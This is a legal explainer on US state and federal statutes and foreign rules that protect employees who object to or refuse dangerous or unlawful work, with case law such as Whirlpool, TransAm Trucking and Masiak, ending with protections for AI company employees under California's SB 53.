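New Jersey's legislature passed the Conscientious Employee Protection Act in 1986, six years after *Pierce*. Section 34:19-3(c) of the New Jersey Revised Statutes (2023) protects an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in" an activity that the employee reasonably believes violates the law (including by deceiving customers or investors), is fraudulent or criminal, or is "incompatible with a clear mandate of public policy" on health, safety, welfare or the environment.

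The third group matters most for lawful work, since a practice can conflict with public policy without breaking a particular statute. The legislature kept the phrase "clear mandate" from *Pierce* but added "reasonably believes", so an employee can be protected even if mistaken about whether the practice conflicts with the policy. The belief must still concern a recognized policy, and a general conviction that a project is too risky is not enough. Licensed and certified health professionals may also refuse to take part in what they reasonably believe is "improper quality of patient care".

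Objecting is enough by itself, whereas California's protection for refusals does not cover an employee who objects but keeps working.

The act covers people who work for wages under an employer's direction. In *Joel S. Lippman, M.D. v. Ethicon, Inc. and Johnson & Johnson, Inc* (2015), the Supreme Court of New Jersey considered whether that includes people whose job is to watch for danger. Joel Lippman was a physician at Ethicon, which makes surgical products, and he repeatedly objected to selling products he thought were unsafe. The company argued that he had only been doing his job. The court unanimously held that such employees have the same protection as other employees and do not have to exhaust every internal channel first. The opposite rule would have excluded the staff most likely to recognize a hazard.

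*Mehlman v. Mobil Oil* (1998) shows how broad the third group can be. Myron Mehlman, a toxicologist at Mobil, told managers of its Japanese subsidiary that their gasoline contained too much benzene, which causes cancer, and that they should reduce the level or stop selling the gasoline. Mobil dismissed him soon afterwards, and a jury found for him. New Jersey's supreme court upheld the verdict, ruling that the act covers dangers to people outside the state. He did not have to know which policy he was relying on when he objected, but a court must be able to identify one later.

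An employee does not have to give the employer formal notice before refusing. According to Monmouth University's workplace notice *Conscientious Employee Protection Act*, however, the act normally requires an employee to tell a supervisor in writing and allow a reasonable time to correct the problem before disclosing it to a public body.

### New York's section 740

Since January 2022, section 740 of New York's Labor Law, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, has protected an employee who "objects to, or refuses to participate in any such activity, policy or practice". The word "such" refers to the paragraph on disclosure, which covers anything the employee "reasonably believes" violates the law or creates a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. The earlier version protected an employee who refused only if the activity was actually "in violation of a law,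 rule or regulation".

Read naturally, the section therefore protects a person who refuses lawful work because of a reasonable fear for the public, even if the work violates no statute, regulation or professional code. This is broader than New Jersey's act, which still requires a mandate of public policy.

The section applies to any private employer with at least one employee, in any industry, unlike New York's RAISE Act, which is specific to AI. It also covers former employees and independent contractors who have no employees of their own. It applies whether or not raising the problem was part of the person's job.

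Appellate judges have confirmed that a reasonable belief is enough. The employee in *Spiegel v 226 Realty* had complained that hotel windows without safety bars were left wide open and that flammable materials blocked a fire exit. Spiegel could not prove an actual violation and would have lost under the old wording (New York Appellate Digest, 2024). The court applied the new wording to the earlier events and revived the claim, according to Pospis Law's *First Department Reverses Dismissal of NY Labor Law § 740 Whistleblower Claim* (2024).

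The statute does not define a "substantial and specific danger", so courts have worked out its meaning, mostly in cases about complaints rather than refusals. In *Lawlor v Wymbs, Inc* (2023), an employee had complained in June 2020 that his employer let a visitor into the workplace without a mask. An appeals court let him sue, finding it "hardly 'mere speculation'" that this exposed staff and their families to a deadly virus before vaccines existed. The danger must be more than theoretical, but it need not have hurt anyone.

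Robert Hannah, a dentist, alleged that his employer dismissed him after he reported that a colleague with Covid symptoms was working without a mask near unvaccinated patients. By July 2022, no masking rule applied to private dental offices. In *Hannah v Lifebridge Dental PLLC* (2023), a trial judge accepted that the employer had broken no law, but let the claim proceed under the wording added in 2022 because Hannah had alleged a reasonable belief in a danger to public health. The employer had relied on *HC2, Inc. v. Delaney*, a federal decision under the old wording. Pospis Law's *COVID Whistleblower Retaliation (NY Labor Law § 740) Claim Dismissed* (2020) describes how the court in that case held that health agencies' Covid guidance could not support a claim because it was not law.

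In May 2026 a federal court also let a Chartwell Pharmaceuticals executive pursue a claim that the company dismissed him for reporting unsafe manufacturing, according to Bloomberg Law's *Case* (2026). But working in a job that affects public safety is not enough to sustain a claim. Carter Ledyard & Milburn, which represented the employer, reports in *Retaliation Claim Against Carter Ledyard's Client Dismissed* (2025) that a Brooklyn judge rejected the claim of a supervising pharmacist who had complained about covering several roles and then resigned. The judge found that the pharmacist had reported nothing he could reasonably believe was illegal, and that the pharmacy had wanted to keep him.

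Courts have decided few cases about refusals under the new wording. The most useful is *Azhar v BlackRock Inc* (2026), from a trial judge in Manhattan. Hamdan Azhar alleged that a manager at BlackRock, an investment company, had steered a contract to her husband's firm without disclosing the marriage. He says he told his supervisor that this was illegal and refused to endorse or take part in an extension of the contract. BlackRock dismissed him a week later, citing a complaint from the contractor about his behavior. The judge let the claim proceed in March 2026 because Azhar could reasonably have believed that the arrangement broke financial laws. He did not have to prove that it did, but a breach of internal company policy would not have been enough. The judge considered Azhar's report to his supervisor and his refusal together, so the ruling does not settle whether the law protects an employee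 who refuses without also reporting the problem.

Trial judges disagree about whether a suspected violation must also endanger the public. In *Batayneh v Reunited Clothing, LLC* (2025), another Manhattan judge dismissed a claim based on accusations of fraud because financial wrongdoing does not threaten public health or safety. She relied on decisions that applied the old wording. Her reading is hard to reconcile with the current text, which joins illegality and danger with "or", and it conflicts with the result in *Azhar*. The disagreement matters little to an employee who refuses because of a danger to the public, who must show the danger either way.

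New York's notice rule, like New Jersey's, applies only to disclosures to a public body, not to refusals. An employee who plans to contact a regulator must usually first make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and allow time to correct the problem, with exceptions for cases such as an imminent and serious danger. As in California, an employee who refuses an assignment would still be wise to tell a supervisor why.

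Pierce might have lost even under section 740. Her objection to the project would have counted as a protected act, and she would not have needed to rely on the Hippocratic oath or any other code. But she would have had to show that she reasonably believed there was a substantial and specific danger, and she answered "I didn't know" when asked under oath whether the formula was unsafe.

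## When may workers refuse work that endangers themselves?

American workers may refuse an assignment that they reasonably believe could kill or seriously injure them, but usually only if they have no time to call a government inspector and no other way to avoid the danger. They don't have to show that the order was illegal or, as Grace Pierce had to, point to a clear mandate of public policy. Canada, Britain and the European Union have similar rules, some more generous. Nearly all of these rules are meant for workers who step away from a danger at the workplace, so they rarely help an engineer who worries that a product will harm its users.

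### Whirlpool v. Marshall

At Whirlpool's appliance plant in Marion, Ohio, overhead conveyors carried parts, and a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor caught anything that fell. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week clearing the screen. They usually stood on its iron frame but sometimes had to step onto the mesh. Several had fallen partly through it, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. The company began installing heavier mesh in 1973. On June 28, 1974, a worker fell to his death through a section that still had the old mesh.

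Whirlpool then ordered maintenance staff to keep off both the mesh and the frame. Two of them, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, still thought the screen was unsafe. They complained to the maintenance superintendent, inspected the screen with their foreman, and asked the plant's safety director how to reach OSHA, the federal workplace-safety agency. He told them they "had better stop and think about what [they] were doing", but he gave them the contact details, and Deemer called the agency that day. The next night their foreman told them to work on a section of the old screen, apparently against the company's own order. When they refused, the company sent them home without pay for the last six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

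The Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 forbids employers to punish an employee for using "any right afforded by" the act. The act does not mention a right to refuse work, but the Secretary of Labor had issued a regulation interpreting it to include one. Whirlpool argued that Congress had already rejected such a right when it dropped two proposals. One, known as "strike with pay", would have let workers stay away from toxic substances on full wages, and the other would have let federal officials shut down a dangerous plant.

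The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corp. v. Marshall* (1980). It found that the strike-with-pay proposal dealt with slower hazards, since workers could have used it only after the government had found a substance toxic and the employer had been given 60 days to respond. Congress had also objected mainly to the pay. The regulation let workers avoid conditions that they believed posed "grave dangers to their own safety". It did not let anyone close a plant, and it gave workers no power to make the employer fix the hazard or to clear other people out of the area. The Court thought it would be anomalous to read a law meant to prevent deaths as forbidding workers to leave conditions they believed could kill them.

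The right to refuse is still an exception. Under the regulation, employees generally have no right to walk off the job over potentially unsafe conditions, because they can ask for an inspection. An employer may also lawfully dismiss a worker who relies on the regulation if a court later finds that the worker acted unreasonably or in bad faith.

### The conditions for a protected refusal

The regulation is 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2). In a memo to OSHA's regional offices, Garrahan (2016), in *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)*, set out five conditions that a refusal must meet:

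1. **Reasonable fear of death or serious injury.** A reasonable person in the same circumstances would have to conclude that the danger was real. Lesser injuries don't count.
2. **Good faith.** The worker must actually hold that fear and not use it as an excuse.
3. **No reasonable alternative.** Investigators ask whether the worker could have done a different task, or could easily have done the same task more safely.
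4. **No time for an inspection.** The danger must be too urgent for the worker to get it removed through the usual enforcement channels.
5. **A request to the employer.** Where possible, the worker must have asked the employer to correct the danger, without success.

OSHA's guidance is inconsistent about whether the danger must be imminent. A checklist attached to Garrahan's memo tells investigators that the risk need not be "imminent", but OSHA's *Workers' Right to Refuse Dangerous Work* tells workers that they must genuinely believe an imminent danger exists. The Supreme Court also used the word "imminent". A worker would be wise to assume that the danger must be imminent.

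The time condition has caused the most trouble. One laborer refused to drive a forklift, saying he had not been trained to use it, and his employer dismissed him about ten minutes later. OSHA rejected his complaint because he had not called the agency first. Garrahan wrote that the investigator should have asked whether the laborer had time to call. In fiscal year 2014, about 22 percent of the cases that OSHA's review bodies discussed involved a possible misapplication of the refusal rule. If trained investigators often get the rule wrong afterwards, a worker can hardly be expected to apply it confidently on the spot.

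Many workers who fail the test still have a claim because they complained before they refused. Garrahan described a laborer who blamed poor protective equipment for the infection in his hands. He reported the problem and raised it again when his staffing agency sent him back to the same site. The agency dismissed him for insubordination. His refusal was probably unprotected, but his complaints were protected, and OSHA should have investigated whether they were the real reason for the dismissal. Reporting a problem before refusing also helps employees under California's section 1102.5.

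### Pay and deadlines

The Supreme Court said that Whirlpool's reprimands of Deemer and Cornwell were clearly discrimination, but it sent back to the trial court the question of whether the company owed them pay for the six hours they did not work. An employer discriminates only by treating one employee worse than others in a similar position, so an employer that never pays for hours not worked can argue that it treated the refusing worker like everyone else. A federal claim may therefore protect a worker's job without covering the wages lost while the danger lasts.

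Section 11(c) of the act also gives an employee only 30 days after the retaliation to complain to OSHA. If OSHA declines to act, the employee cannot sue under that section, because only the Labor Department can bring the case.

Section 6311 of California's Labor Code, reproduced in FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*, forbids an employer to lay off or discharge someone for refusing work that would violate the code or a workplace-safety standard and create "a real and apparent hazard" to the employee or fellow employees. The worker doesn't have to fear death or serious injury, and danger to a colleague is enough. The work must also violate a safety rule, and *Protection from Wildfire Smoke*, a guide from Cal/OSHA, the state's workplace-safety agency, treats the violation and the hazard as separate requirements. The code's general duty to provide a safe workplace counts as one of the rules,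 which makes a violation easier to find. But the section doesn't mention reasonable belief, so a worker who is wrong about the violation could run into the same problem as Patrick Nejadian.

A worker who wins under section 6311 can recover wages for the time without work. Assemblymember LaShae Sharp-Collins, quoted in Safety+Health's *California bill seeks to strengthen people's right to refuse unsafe work*, argued that the section is still too hard to use, partly because it gives no right to refuse with pay. The section covers an employee who is "otherwise not paid" because of a refusal, but the employee has to sue for the money, and few people can go without wages during a lawsuit. Her bill, AB 1371, would have protected refusals based on a reasonable fear of injury or illness to the worker or other employees, according to the California Hospital Association's *AB 1371 (Sharp-Collins, D-La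 Mesa)*. The association opposed the bill, which died in January 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA AB1371* (2025).

### Rules in other countries

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labor standards, adopted Convention 155 on workplace safety in 1981. Article 13 requires countries to protect workers from "undue consequences" for leaving a work situation they have reasonable justification to believe presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Each country decides what counts as undue. The United States has not ratified the convention.

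Article 8(4) of European Union Directive 89/391 (1989) similarly bars employers from putting workers at any disadvantage for leaving their workstation or a dangerous area because of "serious, imminent and unavoidable danger". Neither text requires workers to show that there was no time to call an inspector, although a danger that is imminent and unavoidable will rarely leave time to do so.

Canada has the most developed procedure. Under the Canada Labour Code, which covers federally regulated industries such as banks and airlines, an employee may refuse work that he or she has reasonable cause to believe is a danger to the employee or to another employee. The refusal then goes through stages:

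- The employee reports the refusal, and the employer investigates in the employee's presence.
- If they disagree, representatives of management and staff investigate together.
- If the employee still refuses, the employer must notify the federal labor authorities, and a government official can investigate and rule on whether the danger exists.

The employee can generally keep refusing until the official rules. An official who finds no danger can end the right to refuse, subject to appeal. Ontario has a similar procedure for most other workplaces, with an added safeguard. While an inspector's decision is pending, the employer may give the task to someone else only after telling that person about the refusal and the reasons for it.

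A Canadian worker can therefore get an answer from an official while still employed, whereas Nejadian waited years for his. A mistaken refusal can temporarily delay the employer's work, but that is less serious than the death a mistaken order to continue could cause.

### "Himself or other persons"

Section 44 of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers from punishment short of dismissal, such as docked pay, and section 100 makes a dismissal automatically unfair. Both sections cover people who leave or stay away from the workplace because of a danger they reasonably believe to be serious and imminent, and anyone who takes "appropriate steps to protect himself or other persons from the danger".

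Mr. Masiak had worked as a restaurant chef for just over a month when he refused to cook partly defrosted chicken that he thought could make customers ill, and left. His employer argued that "other persons" in the act meant other employees. An employment tribunal agreed and rejected his claim. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that the words include members of the public. It found no such limit in the act or in the European directive behind it, according to Thompsons' *Harvest Press Limited v McCaffrey*, a summary by a law firm that acts for trade unions. The appeal tribunal sent the case back for a new hearing without deciding whether Masiak should win.

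The ruling goes well beyond the American rule. The federal regulation does not protect a chef who refuses the chicken when it poses no danger to the chef, and California's section 6311 covers only danger to the worker or fellow employees. The law for seamen that OSHA describes is one exception.

The British right also starts on the first day of employment, whereas ordinary unfair-dismissal claims have required a period of service. But an employer has a defense if the employee's steps were so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed him for taking them. A chef who threw out good food on a hunch could lose his claim for that reason.

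### Dangers that reach strangers later

Suppose an engineer refuses to finish a piece of software because she believes it will injure people after its release in three months. The federal American rule would not protect her, because she is in no danger herself. Even if the rule covered danger to others, she would not qualify, because three months is plenty of time to contact an authority. OSHA's inspectors deal with hazards to workers, so a call to them would probably not get the software examined. The Canadian procedure would not help her either, since it covers only danger to employees. To extend it to products, a government would need inspectors who could judge whether a product was safe.

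There is a sensible reason for the focus on workers. Deemer and Cornwell removed themselves from danger by refusing to step onto the screen, whereas the engineer's refusal protects nobody unless the company changes its plans or cannot replace her. This argument isn't decisive, though, because the appeal tribunal thought the law could protect Masiak for refusing to serve the chicken, even though another cook could have served it.

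*Masiak* is the best precedent for an engineer in Britain, but the requirement that the danger be "serious and imminent" is a large obstacle. The chicken in that case could have reached a customer within the hour. An engineer who refuses to release a product on the day it is due out, because of a known, dangerous defect, has a plausible argument, but the argument is much weaker if the engineer objects months earlier, when the company could still change course cheaply.

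A later case could narrow the rule further. In *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting* (2022), the courts rejected a claim by an employee who had stayed away from work early in the Covid pandemic. The law firm DAC Beachcroft reads the decision to mean that the danger must arise at the employee's workplace. The Court of Appeal ruled only on the right to leave or stay away, because Rodgers had already dropped his argument about protecting "other persons". If later judges apply the same requirement to protecting others, the law would still cover a chef whose customers eat on the premises, but probably not an engineer whose users are elsewhere.

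### Content moderators and data labelers

Some people who work on AI face danger themselves. A data center technician told to repair live high-voltage equipment can use the same rules as a maintenance worker at Whirlpool. The harder cases involve the overlapping jobs of content moderators, who review violent or sexual material for online platforms, and data labelers, who sort such material to teach AI systems to recognize it. *Time* reported in 2023 that Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama had labeled descriptions of sexual abuse and violence for OpenAI.

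A group of moderators whom Sama hired in Nairobi to review posts for Meta say the work caused them lasting psychological harm, according to Ngugi (2026) in *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health*. Their legal fight is partly about whether Meta is responsible for them, since it never formally employed them. Their claims of harm are allegations, but a labor court in Barcelona accepted a similar claim in January 2024, when it ruled that the mental illness of a moderator who had reviewed content for Meta through a contractor was a work injury. Neither dispute was about a refusal to work.

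In the United States, a moderator who refused would first have to show that psychological harm is a "serious injury". The regulation does not define the term, and a recent ruling on a different part of the act suggests that courts may read it narrowly. After an explosion at an Exxon refinery in Texas in 2021, a technician went into the burning unit twice to help firefighters find and close valves. Four clinicians diagnosed the technician with post-traumatic stress disorder. Exxon did not record it as a work-related illness, and OSHA fined the company $691. In *Exxon Mobil Corporation v. Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission* (2026), the federal appeals court that covers Texas threw out the fine and the rule behind it, holding that "illnesses" in the act's recordkeeping section means only physical ones.

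The New Republic's *The Federal Circuit Court That Doesn't Think Mental Illness Is Real* argues that modern medicine does not separate mental and physical harm so sharply, and that no persuasive evidence shows Congress meant to. That is a fair criticism of the result, but an employer facing a moderator's claim would certainly cite the case, along with the act's general safety duty, which refers to "serious physical harm".

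In *Whirlpool* (1980), the Supreme Court asked only whether the refusal regulation was a permissible reading of the act. The court in Wilson's case, following a 2024 Supreme Court decision, required the best reading. Lower courts must still follow *Whirlpool*, but OSHA would now find it harder to extend the right to psychological harm with a new regulation.

Timing is a problem in every country because moderators usually describe harm that builds up over months of exposure. This leaves time to complain and makes it hard to call any single shift an imminent danger. A moderator diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder, whose manager orders an immediate return to violent footage, would have a better case. Canada's federal definition of danger is more promising because it covers a threat that is "imminent or serious". But employees there cannot refuse a danger that is a normal condition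 of their employment, and an employer could argue that viewing disturbing material is a normal condition of a moderator's job.

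## Which industries protect refusal for the sake of public safety?

Federal law protects some refusals in trucking, rail, public transit, shipping, nuclear power and consumer products, where an employee who obeys a bad order can injure strangers. The statutes for these industries contain refusal clauses, which forbid employers to punish employees for refusing to take part in specified conduct. Only the transport laws protect employees who refuse lawful work because it is dangerous. Nuclear and consumer-product workers have to point to an actual or suspected violation of the law. The federal AI whistleblower bill has no refusal clause.

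### The wording of four laws

The trucking and rail laws each contain separate clauses for illegal work and dangerous work:

| Clause | What the employee may refuse | Is a reasonable belief enough? | Must the employee tell the employer first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trucking, illegality | Operating a vehicle in violation of a federal safety rule | No | No |
| Trucking, danger | Operating a vehicle whose condition threatens serious injury to the employee or the public | Yes | Yes, and must have failed to get it corrected |
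| Rail, illegality | Violating a federal railroad safety rule, or helping to | Not stated, but the employee must act in good faith | No |
| Rail, danger | Working, or approving equipment or track, in the face of imminent danger of death or serious injury | Yes | Where possible |
| Nuclear power | A practice that federal nuclear law forbids | Not stated | Yes, and must identify the illegality |
| Consumer products | Any task that violates federal product-safety law | Yes | No |

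OSHA investigates complaints under all four laws. A proposal for fiscal year 2027 would limit it to complaints under the general workplace-safety act, according to JD Supra.

The trucking law is the *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)*. OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)* (2019) gives an example of each kind of refusal. In the first, an employer allows 20 hours for a trip from New York to Georgia that takes about 14 hours of driving. Federal rules require a 10-hour break after at most 11 hours of driving, so the driver takes the break and arrives after 24 hours. Taking the break counts as a lawful refusal. In the second, a driver reports a defective steering bolt on a dump truck, and the owner orders him to drive it anyway. He may refuse because he reasonably fears an accident, and he doesn't have to show that the truck broke a rule.

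OSHA's advice is inconsistent about whether drivers must first ask the employer to correct the problem. Its public summary of refusal rights applies this condition to both kinds of refusal, but its desk aid applies it only to refusals based on danger. Drivers who have the chance should ask in either case.

The *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)* is stricter about danger, explicitly requiring that it be imminent. Its conditions closely resemble those of the workplace-safety rule in *Whirlpool*. In a case reported in OSHA's *News Releases*, the agency found that Union Pacific had violated the FRSA by firing an Arkansas yardman who warned managers about nearby lightning and refused to work.

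The rail law also protects employees who refuse to authorize the use of equipment or track that they inspect or repair. An inspector who declines to sign may be in no personal danger, so this clause protects a refusal made only to protect others. The same strict conditions apply, so an inspector who objects months before a new line opens would struggle to show that the danger was imminent.

Under the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA), nuclear workers may refuse a practice "made unlawful" by federal nuclear law, but only if they have identified the "alleged illegality" to the employer. The word "alleged" suggests some tolerance for workers who are mistaken about the law, while "made unlawful" suggests that the practice must actually be illegal.

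Employees who refuse a task only because they prefer a different technique or tool are usually not protected. The Secretary of Labor ruled this way in *Abu-Hejli v. Potomac Electric Power* (1993), a water-pollution case. According to the Labor Department's *Nuclear & Environmental Digest*, the department's review board later declined to apply the ruling to a plant that dismantled nuclear weapons, because the earlier case involved an analyst who had refused office work.

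The Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA) has the most generous wording for refusals based on illegality. It protects employees of manufacturers, distributors and retailers who object to, or refuse to take part in, any "activity, policy, practice, or assigned task" that they reasonably believe violates a law enforced by the Consumer Product Safety Commission. Employees are protected even if they are reasonably mistaken, and they do not have to warn the employer first. But the clause does not protect an employee who thinks a product is dangerous and knows of no rule against it. OSHA lists seven laws that protect employees who refuse because they reasonably believe there is a violation.

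### TransAm Trucking v. Administrative Review Board

Alphonse Maddin was driving a tractor-trailer through Illinois for TransAm Trucking on a freezing night in January 2009. He pulled over at about 11 p.m. with his fuel gauge below empty. When he tried to leave ten minutes later, the trailer's brakes had frozen. TransAm told him a repair truck would come. His cab's heater was not working either, and he fell asleep. His cousin called at about 1:18 a.m. and noticed his speech was slurred. Maddin's torso was numb and he could not feel his feet. He called the company again, and the dispatcher told him to "hang in there".

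About half an hour later, Maddin unhitched the trailer and told his supervisor, Larry Cluck, that he was leaving to find help. Cluck told him either to drag the trailer with its frozen brakes or to stay with it. Maddin drove off in the truck without the trailer. The repair truck arrived less than 15 minutes later, and he came back to meet it. TransAm fired him within a week for abandoning his load.

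The company did not dispute that Maddin reasonably feared serious injury from both options, or that he had been unable to get the brakes fixed. It argued that he had not "refused to operate" a vehicle, because he had driven one away. OSHA dismissed his complaint, but an administrative law judge and the Labor Department's Administrative Review Board both ruled for him. In *TransAm Trucking, Inc. v. Administrative Review Board* (2016), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the board's decision by two votes to one.

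The board had read "operate" to include any use of a vehicle under the driver's control, so drivers could refuse to operate a vehicle by refusing to use it as instructed, even if they ended up driving it. For example, a driver told to haul an overweight trailer could refuse by unloading part of the cargo before finishing the trip. The majority deferred to this reading because the statute does not define "operate" and the reading served the statute's safety purpose. It added that a dictionary definition, "control the functioning of", would have led to the same result.

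Judge Neil Gorsuch, who joined the Supreme Court the following year, dissented. He argued that the statute gave Maddin a right not to operate the truck, which TransAm had respected by letting him sit and wait, and that the company dismissed him for operating it in a way it had forbidden. Gorsuch compared him to an employee who may use an office computer as directed or not use it at all, but has no right to write a novel on it. He also thought judges should not stretch the statute's words to serve a purpose as general as "health and safety", because Congress may have been able to agree only on a right not to operate the vehicle.

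The dissent drew a lot of criticism, including from the law professor Eric Posner in *Gorsuch's bizarre "frozen trucker" opinion*. Gorsuch's reading of "refuse to operate" is closer to how most people would use the phrase. But it gives the driver a right that is useless in a case like this one, because sitting still endangered Maddin. Gorsuch also gives little weight to Cluck's other option, dragging the trailer, which Maddin plainly refused.

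Maddin won reinstatement and back pay with interest seven and a half years after the incident. A driver in the same position might not win today, because the majority relied on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024. A court would now have to decide for itself what "operate" means.

The rail law's wording would have avoided the argument over definitions. It protects "refusing to work" when confronted by a hazardous condition, and Maddin refused to do the work Cluck had assigned when he left the trailer. Whether Maddin had a reasonable alternative would still have mattered.

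### A trailer full of chickens

Timothy Bailey hauled chickens from farms to a processing plant owned by Koch Foods. On July 25, 2007, he drove a load that weighed about 84,000 pounds, 4,000 over the legal limit. The next day he found the same type of trailer waiting at the farm, thought it was overweight too, and refused to take it. Another driver took it. Bailey waited about half an hour while the crew loaded a different trailer, which he drove to the plant. Koch Foods suspended him and then dismissed him for refusing a reasonable assignment and slowing production.

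Bailey's supervisor testified that the trailer had been within the limit, though the weight ticket was not in evidence. The Administrative Review Board ruled for Bailey because he reasonably believed the trailer was overweight. In *Koch Foods, Inc. v. Secretary, U.S. Dept. of Labor* (2013), the Eleventh Circuit threw out that decision. Judge Friedman wrote that the clause applies only when "the operation violates" a rule, so it does not protect a driver who is wrong about the violation. The court sent the case back for the board to decide whether the trailer had been overweight.

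The trucking law protects drivers who *complain* about a violation they reasonably but wrongly believe exists. The court thought Congress could sensibly have given refusals less protection because they can seriously disrupt an employer's work. California's appeals court reached the same result in *Nejadian*, based mainly on the wording of the state's statute.

An actual-violation rule is easier for employees to work under in trucking than in Nejadian's job, because many trucking rules set numerical limits that a driver can check, such as those on weight and driving hours. But a driver at a farm may have no way to weigh the trailer. Bailey would have had difficulty using the clause on danger, which allows for reasonable mistakes, because he had not asked the company to correct the problem.

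### Federal employees

Timothy Rainey, a State Department official, oversaw a contractor on an African training program. In 2013 his supervisor ordered him to tell the contractor to rehire a subcontractor it had terminated. Rainey refused because he believed this would violate the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's rulebook for buying goods and services. His supervisor took away his contract duties.

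The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 protected federal employees who refused an order that would require them "to violate a law". In *Rainey v. Merit Sys. Protection Bd* (2016), the Federal Circuit held that "a law" meant a statute, so Rainey had no protection for refusing to violate a regulation. Elsewhere in the same paragraph of the Act, Congress had written "law, rule, or regulation", which suggested that it meant "a law" to be narrower. A year earlier, the Supreme Court had read "law" the same way in a neighboring provision.

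The court also looked at the history. Federal employees had traditionally worked under the rule "comply, then grieve", meaning they obeyed an order first and challenged it afterwards. At a 1987 hearing on the bill, the Senior Executives Association asked Congress to keep that rule except in life-threatening situations. The final wording was a compromise between lawful government and managers' wish to prevent insubordination. The judges acknowledged that Rainey's policy arguments had some force but said only Congress could change the statute. In December 2016 the Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal.

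Congress amended the statute six months later through the *Follow the Rules Act* (2017), which inserted "rule, or regulation" after "law". In the House debate, reproduced in the *Congressional Record*, Representative James Comer said the court had forced employees to choose between their superior's orders and their agency's rules. Representative Glenn Grothman argued that employees are probably ordered to break regulations more often than statutes. His point applies outside government too, since agencies write most detailed safety standards as regulations.

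The act protects employees who disclose what they "reasonably" believe is a violation, but even after the amendment, it protects refusal only when an order "would require" a violation. A federal employee therefore has more reason to worry about being wrong when refusing an order than when reporting it.

### Choices in drafting a refusal clause

A refusal clause has to specify what counts as refusing. The phrase "operate a vehicle" was narrow enough to put Maddin's job in doubt, whereas "refused to participate in" an "assigned task" covers almost any instruction. If some employees approve work that others carry out, the clause should also mention withholding approval, as the rail law does.

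They also have to decide whether the work must be illegal, dangerous or either. A rule against the work gives judges something definite to apply, but it does not help where regulators have not yet written one. A clause based on danger covers those cases but leads to more disputes about how dangerous the work was. Judges can settle these disputes fairly easily when a truck's brakes are frozen, because drivers broadly agree on what makes a truck unsafe, but they would find it harder in a case like Grace Pierce's, where the experts disagreed.

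A clause that protects refusals based on danger also needs to limit which dangers count. The trucking law requires the danger to come from the vehicle's condition, while the law for seamen covers any duty that could seriously injure the crew or the public. The rail law requires the danger to be imminent, which keeps refusals rare but, like the workplace-safety rule, excludes harm that develops slowly or occurs later.

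An actual-violation rule also makes employees bear the consequences of their honest mistakes, as Nejadian did, while a reasonable-belief rule requires employers to tolerate some refusals of lawful work. The reasonable-belief rule is better when lives are at stake and a refusal would only cause a delay.

Requiring the employee to speak up first is sensible in most cases because it gives the employer a chance to fix the problem, explain why the order is lawful or find someone else. The rail law's "where possible" is better than an absolute requirement because it allows for emergencies. Contractors at Energy Department sites face a stricter rule under *10 C.F.R. § 708.7*. They must ask the employer to correct the problem before refusing, and then report it within 30 days to the employer or a suitable official. This makes it harder to refuse quietly and leave the danger for someone else.

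A right to refuse is of limited use if an employer can make staff sign it away. Under both the trucking and rail laws, no agreement, policy or condition of employment can waive the employee's rights.

### Objections to refusal clauses

Critics worry that employees will refuse lawful work by mistake. Bailey may have done so, and his employer lost about half an hour. Another driver took the trailer he had refused, so the chickens on it still reached the plant. That is a short delay to accept for a rule that keeps overweight trucks off the road, but one case cannot show how much disruption mistakes usually cause. A refusal can also create a danger. TransAm accused Maddin of leaving the trailer by the highway without hazard lights or warning devices, although it never claimed to have dismissed him for that. A clause can address this risk by requiring, as the rail law does, that the employee had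 no reasonable alternative.

OSHA reports that it opened only 22 cases under the consumer-products law in the six fiscal years from 2018 to 2023, even though that law accepts reasonable mistakes, requires no warning and covers a huge number of employers. The agency opened 106 under the nuclear law, 1,123 under the rail law and 1,755 under the trucking law, whose illegality clause is one of the strictest. These figures count every kind of retaliation complaint, including those about reporting, and the consumer-products number may be low partly because few employees know about the law. They are still hard to reconcile with the prediction that generous wording encourages unjustified refusals on a large scale.

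Critics can find more support in the rail figures. Congress strengthened the rail law in August 2007, and OSHA's annual count of rail cases rose from 1 in fiscal year 2007 to 331 in 2011, according to *Cases Received* (2012). By 2023 it had fallen to 134. A new law can therefore lead to a large increase in complaints, but the rail law also protects employees who report injuries or follow a doctor's orders, so it is unclear how much of the increase involved refusals.

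The managers who testified in 1987 were more concerned about disruption, and their argument is strongest for routine, reversible orders. If Rainey had passed on the order, a court or a grievance official could perhaps have undone the damage to the contractor. The argument is weaker when the harm is irreversible, as in a fatal crash, and even the Senior Executives Association made an exception for situations that threaten life.

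Employees could also use a safety refusal as a bargaining tool, for example by raising a hazard during a pay dispute. The transport clauses on danger limit this because the right to refuse ends once the employer has fixed the hazard, so an employee can use it to get new brakes but not a raise. The rail law also requires good faith, and the consumer-products law lets the Labor Department order an employee to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees for a frivolous or bad-faith complaint. OSHA's figures can't be used to measure how often employees use refusals this way, because an employer that gives in to a threat has no reason to retaliate and the employee has nothing to complain about.

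## What do California's SB 53 and other American AI laws protect?

California's SB 53 protects some employees of leading AI companies who report a catastrophic risk, but it does not protect those who refuse work that poses one. New York lawmakers removed the employee protections from their AI law before it took effect, and the main federal bill on AI whistleblowers has no clause protecting refusal. An employee of an AI company who refuses an assignment must therefore rely on general laws, such as section 1102.5 in California and section 740 in New York.

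### Who SB 53 covers

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's *Senate Bill No. 53* in September 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. Most of it requires AI developers to publish information about how they manage severe risks. Its protections for employees are in sections 1107 to 1107.2 of the Labor Code.

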